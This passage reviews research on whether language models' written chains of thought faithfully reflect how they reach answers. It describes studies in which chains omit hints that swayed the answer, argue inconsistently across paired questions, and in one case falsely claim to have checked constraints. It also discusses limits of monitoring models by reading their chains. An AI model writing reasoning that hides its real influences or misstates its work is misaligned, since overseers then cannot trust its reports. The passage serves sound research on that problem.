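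| Test | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Answers changed by cutting (%) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59 | 63 | 11 | 20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82 | 84 | 7 | 15 |
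| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 88 | 90 | 5 | 11 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The model relied heavily on its written steps in algebra but hardly at all in school science, where it could usually answer without them. The figures for how often a mistake in the steps changed the answer may be slightly too high, because the model generated the rest of the chain again and might sometimes have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

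The accuracy gain from chain-of-thought was a poor measure of how much the answers depended on the written steps. On LogiQA, the steps raised the score by only 1 point, yet cutting them changed about a quarter of the answers. The steps must have turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as they turned right answers into wrong ones.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model's choice of words encoded useful information that a reader would not notice. They had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit did not come from the exact phrasing. Replacing the chain with dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit either.

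On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In sums with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also relied less on their steps, and models relied less on them when the sums were shorter. These results show how much a model relies on its steps, but not whether the steps are accurate. A model that can add two numbers directly can still write out the sum and describe the calculation accurately. Lanham and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that larger models reason less faithfully.

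### When an answer needs its steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
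|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tests that were harder for them. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the format stays the same. Gemma's rate of following errors ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a category of facts about the world. The DeepSeek model recovered from errors more often. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for this, but the model was distilled, so it could have learned to check its work from the chains of thought generated by DeepSeek-R1 that it was trained on.

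The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's responses, two human readers counted 24 percent as following the error, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. But the tests still ranked in the same order, with 15 percent on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

Jia and Mu tried both numerical and verbal errors on easy and hard arithmetic to separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of error type. A numerical error might change a 2 to a 7, and a verbal one might confidently assert a wrong answer.

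| Kind of error | GSM8K (%) | Harder multistep arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all their Gemma results and attribute 98.8 percent of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8 percent to the kind of error. In this table, however, the kind of error matters a great deal. On hard arithmetic, numerical errors misled Gemma 46 points more often than verbal ones, while verbal errors misled it only 12 points more often on harder problems than on easier ones. A corrupted step seems to do the most damage when the problem is hard and the step contains a number the model needs.

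Jia and Mu call the steps on easy tasks "decorative", but that doesn't fit the chain-of-thought gains on GSM8K, where written steps at least triple the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size. Most of that model's right answers therefore need a chain of some kind. Jia and Mu's result is compatible with these gains because they let the model keep writing after the error, and a model that recovers from one bad step may still need the chain as a whole. It still had the question and the earlier steps, so it could calculate the right value again in the steps that followed.

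Erasing the entire chain is a more direct test of that need. When He, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ceiling of a Task* with open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but scrambling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. So the model finds the answer while writing the chain, and once the chain is finished, it mostly has to read the answer off it.

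Part of the loss may have another cause. A reasoning model has had little practice at answering without a chain, and might do better with a prompt designed for direct answers. To avoid this problem, He, Fan and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every transformer. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach on it. If a chain is replaced by text that doesn't depend on what it said, then

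accuracy without the chain's content ≤ ceiling

If a model scores 95 percent on a task with a ceiling of 40 percent, at least 55 points must depend on the content of the chain, however its developers trained it. We don't know the ceiling for MATH-500, and the theorem is most informative for long inputs, so we can't use it to determine how much of the loss on MATH-500 was unavoidable. But if the usual conjecture is right, the ceiling falls to chance on a version of the five-cups problem. Small transformers trained on that problem solved it perfectly at every length with a chain and dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

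In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity. On easy MMLU questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text of the chain revealed it. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens with similar accuracy, but only 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Much of the chain is therefore unnecessary on an easy question, while on a hard one the model usually has to write most of it before the answer is settled. When a model backtracked or announced a sudden insight, the probes' predictions nearly always shifted sharply in the same response, so such passages are usually more than a show of thinking.

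### Hints that the chain leaves out

An answer can depend on a chain that hides what influenced the model. In 2023, Turpin and others tested this by biasing the prompt, such as by making the same option the answer to every worked example. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains gave other explanations and didn't mention it.

Chen and others applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, their written steps showed this in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

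Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small Llama and Gemma models. They added a hint pointing to an option the model had not chosen, and looked only at cases where the model switched to that option. The hint was either a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer listed in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the chains did not mention the hint. With the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all the chains left it out.

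Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a transformer does many things in parallel and no short text could list every influence on its answer. When they replaced a silent chain with three dots, the answer sometimes changed, though in fewer than half of cases for most models and hints. They also used a method from Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, which trains the model to forget the content of one step and checks whether its direct answer changes. For the smaller Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the silent chains they could test this way.

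This method shows that a model uses some of the knowledge in its steps even when it answers without writing them. But the standard is lenient, because a chain passes if a single step affects the answer. Tutek and colleagues also found that people did not consider the most influential steps plausible as explanations, so a reader may not pick out the steps that most affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava then drew many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint. For Gemma with the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance was close to 90 percent. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because real unfaithfulness would not go away with more attempts. But repeated sampling produces such a rise whenever mentions are merely uncommon. If each chain mentions the hint 13 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1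 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent. A user who sees one chain would still see no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time. For the metadata and black-square hints, even 16 attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava's most useful result is that chains that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its influence on the answer. A hint can affect the answer directly, bypassing the chain, or indirectly, through the chain. Researchers can estimate the indirect effect by removing the hint from the question and giving the model a chain it wrote when the hint was there. The model may, for instance, have selected arguments that favour the hinted option. The answer then depends on the written steps, but a reader can't tell from them why the model chose those arguments. In the 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they say they do not claim that all chains are faithful,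 only that the absence of hint words doesn't prove a chain unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to mention hints more often may not make their chains of thought reflect the other factors in their decisions.

### Contradictions in ordinary use

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful chains without the artificial situation of a planted hint. They asked models each of 4,834 questions in two forms, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has made a mistake.

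Gemini 2.5 Flash said no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. Each chain of thought looks reasonable alone, but the model applied different standards to the two questions.

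Random mistakes would also produce some contradictions, so the researchers set strict criteria. They drew ten responses to each form of a question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two forms differed by at least 50 points, if the model leaned toward yes or no on the whole group of similar questions, and if the errors went in the direction of that lean. These are the rates for some of the models:

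| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-trained | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04 |

An earlier version of the study reported much higher rates, including 16.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arcuschin and colleagues lowered them by removing ambiguous questions. The test detects only one kind of failure, and only when it leads to contradictory answers, so a model with a low rate may still write unfaithful chains.

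The wording of a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the chain could accurately reflect what the model recalled, even if it recalled wrongly. Many of the contradictions did involve different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18 percent of unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument without changing the facts. Probes could also partly detect the model's leaning toward yes or no before it had written anything.

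Arcuschin and colleagues found a different flaw in models' proofs for questions from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. One question asks for which n positive whole numbers a, b and c can satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then concluded, correctly, that only n = 1 works, and claimed to have examined the constraints carefully, although the chain contains no such examination.

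In a separate chat, the same model recognized the step as invalid. The researchers take this as a sign that it also recognized the error when it wrote the proof. But the model might be better at spotting a gap in a finished proof than at avoiding one, as people often are. The false claim to have examined the constraints is stronger evidence, because the chain describes work that it doesn't contain.

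*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds another kind of case, in which the chain gives no false reason but still doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do. Planting one hint and checking whether the chain mentions it would not detect this.

### Hints that take some working out

A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, tested what happens when a model has to work the hint out. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models could not solve, along with a clue to each answer. Deciphering some of the clues required a calculation, such as adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a phrase.

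METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complicated to use without written steps. It found only three possible cases, all doubtful, in which the model neither showed how it worked out the clue nor said it was using one.

This standard is looser than the one used in the other hint tests. A chain passed if it showed the main steps of deciphering the clue, even if the model falsely claimed that the numbers had come to it in a dream. The models often failed the stricter standard, which requires them to admit using the clue, even when the clue was complicated. So when a task needs written steps, the chain is good evidence of the calculation but less reliable evidence of why the model did it. METR also used an unusual prompt, because without it the models tended to ignore the clues.

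Anthropic reported similar results with simple hints, describing unfaithful chains in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and METR got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it repeated the test. Measurements from 2026 vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study by Young of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on training method than on model size. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Such training rewards a right answer whether or not the chain explains it, so a chain can become less informative as a model improves.

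### Three inferences that don't follow

A higher score with written steps is weak evidence that the steps caused any particular answer, though people often infer that they did. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it answers directly and 80 right when it writes out steps. At least 20 of the 80 right answers needed the steps, but the model might have gotten as many as 60 of them right without the steps.

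It also doesn't show that the content of the steps was responsible. If S is the score with written steps, D the direct score, and R the score when uninformative filler of the same length replaces the steps, then

S − D = (S − R) + (R − D)

Only S − R depends on what the steps say. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, R was no higher than D, so the content accounted for the whole gain. In some newer models filler helps, so R − D is positive and the content accounts for a smaller share of the gain.

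Interventions also have limits. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may rely both on its chain and on computation it never writes down. If a model gives the same answer after its steps are removed, it may still have used them in the original response, just as someone who could have added two numbers in their head may have done it on paper.

Even if a prompt only draws out an ability the model already had, that doesn't mean the model was already reasoning silently. Many people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. They have this ability before they start writing, but they haven't been doing the multiplication silently. Likewise, a model's weights may make each step likely once the previous one is written, yet be unable to produce the final answer directly. The small transformers that He, Fan and colleagues trained are a clear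 case, since the same weights gave perfect answers with the chain and random guesses without it.

Models can sometimes reason silently. Frontier models can solve nested arithmetic without writing steps, and Boppana and colleagues could often read an answer from a model's internal activity early in the chain of thought. But silent reasoning has to be shown separately for each task, and a gain from chain-of-thought prompting doesn't show it. If anything, a large gain suggests that the model could not do all of the reasoning without writing steps.

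Even if a model's ability to reason came from training on code, its chain of thought doesn't have to run like a program, because where an ability came from doesn't determine how it works.

The experiments also show clear differences between chains and programs. A program that multiplies by 7 instead of 2 will normally carry the error through to its output unless it includes a check. Gemma reached the right answer about 96 percent of the time after such an error on GSM8K. On hard arithmetic, its chain behaved more like a program, following the error 64.5 percent of the time. But Gemma had presumably seen the same code in pretraining in both cases, so training on code can't explain the difference. Even program-like behaviour wouldn't show that the model learned it from code, because worked solutions in textbooks also use each result in the next step.

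### Reasoning, or text that resembles it

Some researchers doubt that chains of thought count as reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models reproduce patterns from their training data and fail when a problem departs from those patterns. To control the data completely, they trained small models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate result before the answer.

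On combinations they had seen in training, the models were perfect. When Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested the models on a combination that was missing from the training data, almost none of the responses were entirely correct:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps right (%) | Answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except moving a letter twice | Moving a letter twice | 100 | 0.01 |
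| All except replacing letters twice | Replacing letters twice | 100 | 0.01 |
| Replacing, then moving | Moving, then replacing | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, the models used the order they had learned and wrote NCCYR instead of PPLEA. They still got the right answer, because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a reader who checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that they had mastered the new order. The other two rows have correct steps but wrong answers, so checking only the steps would make it look as if the models had solved the problem.

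The researchers also offer a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss on one example and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

They present the theorem as a foundation for their view, but it gives only an upper limit on the loss and doesn't predict that a model will fail. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which the loss can never exceed anyway. For a combination that never appears in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows anything from perfect performance to complete failure.

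The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they involve very narrow training. Training on at most three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas pretraining on ordinary text covers a huge variety of problems. The models also learned the missing combination quickly when it made up only about 1.5 in 10,000 training examples. Zhao, Tan and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same artificial problems, which answers the objection about model size but not the one about narrow training. They acknowledge that the setting may not capture the richness of natural language.

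Other results show more flexibility. The small models that Prystawski and colleagues trained connected variables that never appeared together in training, and the largest PaLM could join the last letters of the words in names longer than those in its examples. But PaLM's accuracy fell as the names grew longer, which fits the milder claim that chains become less reliable as problems become less familiar.

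The opposing view is that a chain is partial evidence of what the model computed. METR compares it to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task is too long to do in one go. The strongest support comes from tasks that models can't do without writing, because the intermediate results have to appear in the text. A sceptic can reply that the results need not be in a form that people can read. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden content when they ran the paraphrasing test in 2023, but they ran it on only one model, which had not been trained to reason at length.

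The two views are partly about different things. Zhao, Tan and colleagues measure whether a model's way of working carries over to new problems, while tests that corrupt or erase the chain measure whether the answer depends on it. A model could depend on every step it writes and still have learned only a few kinds of steps. Its chains would then be both real computation and imitations of its training data.

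Many researchers nevertheless treat chains as explanations without testing them. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend treating a visible flaw in a chain as a good reason to distrust the answer, but not taking the absence of one as proof that the answer is right, because the model may have left out what mattered. The same advice applies to people who monitor models by reading their chains.
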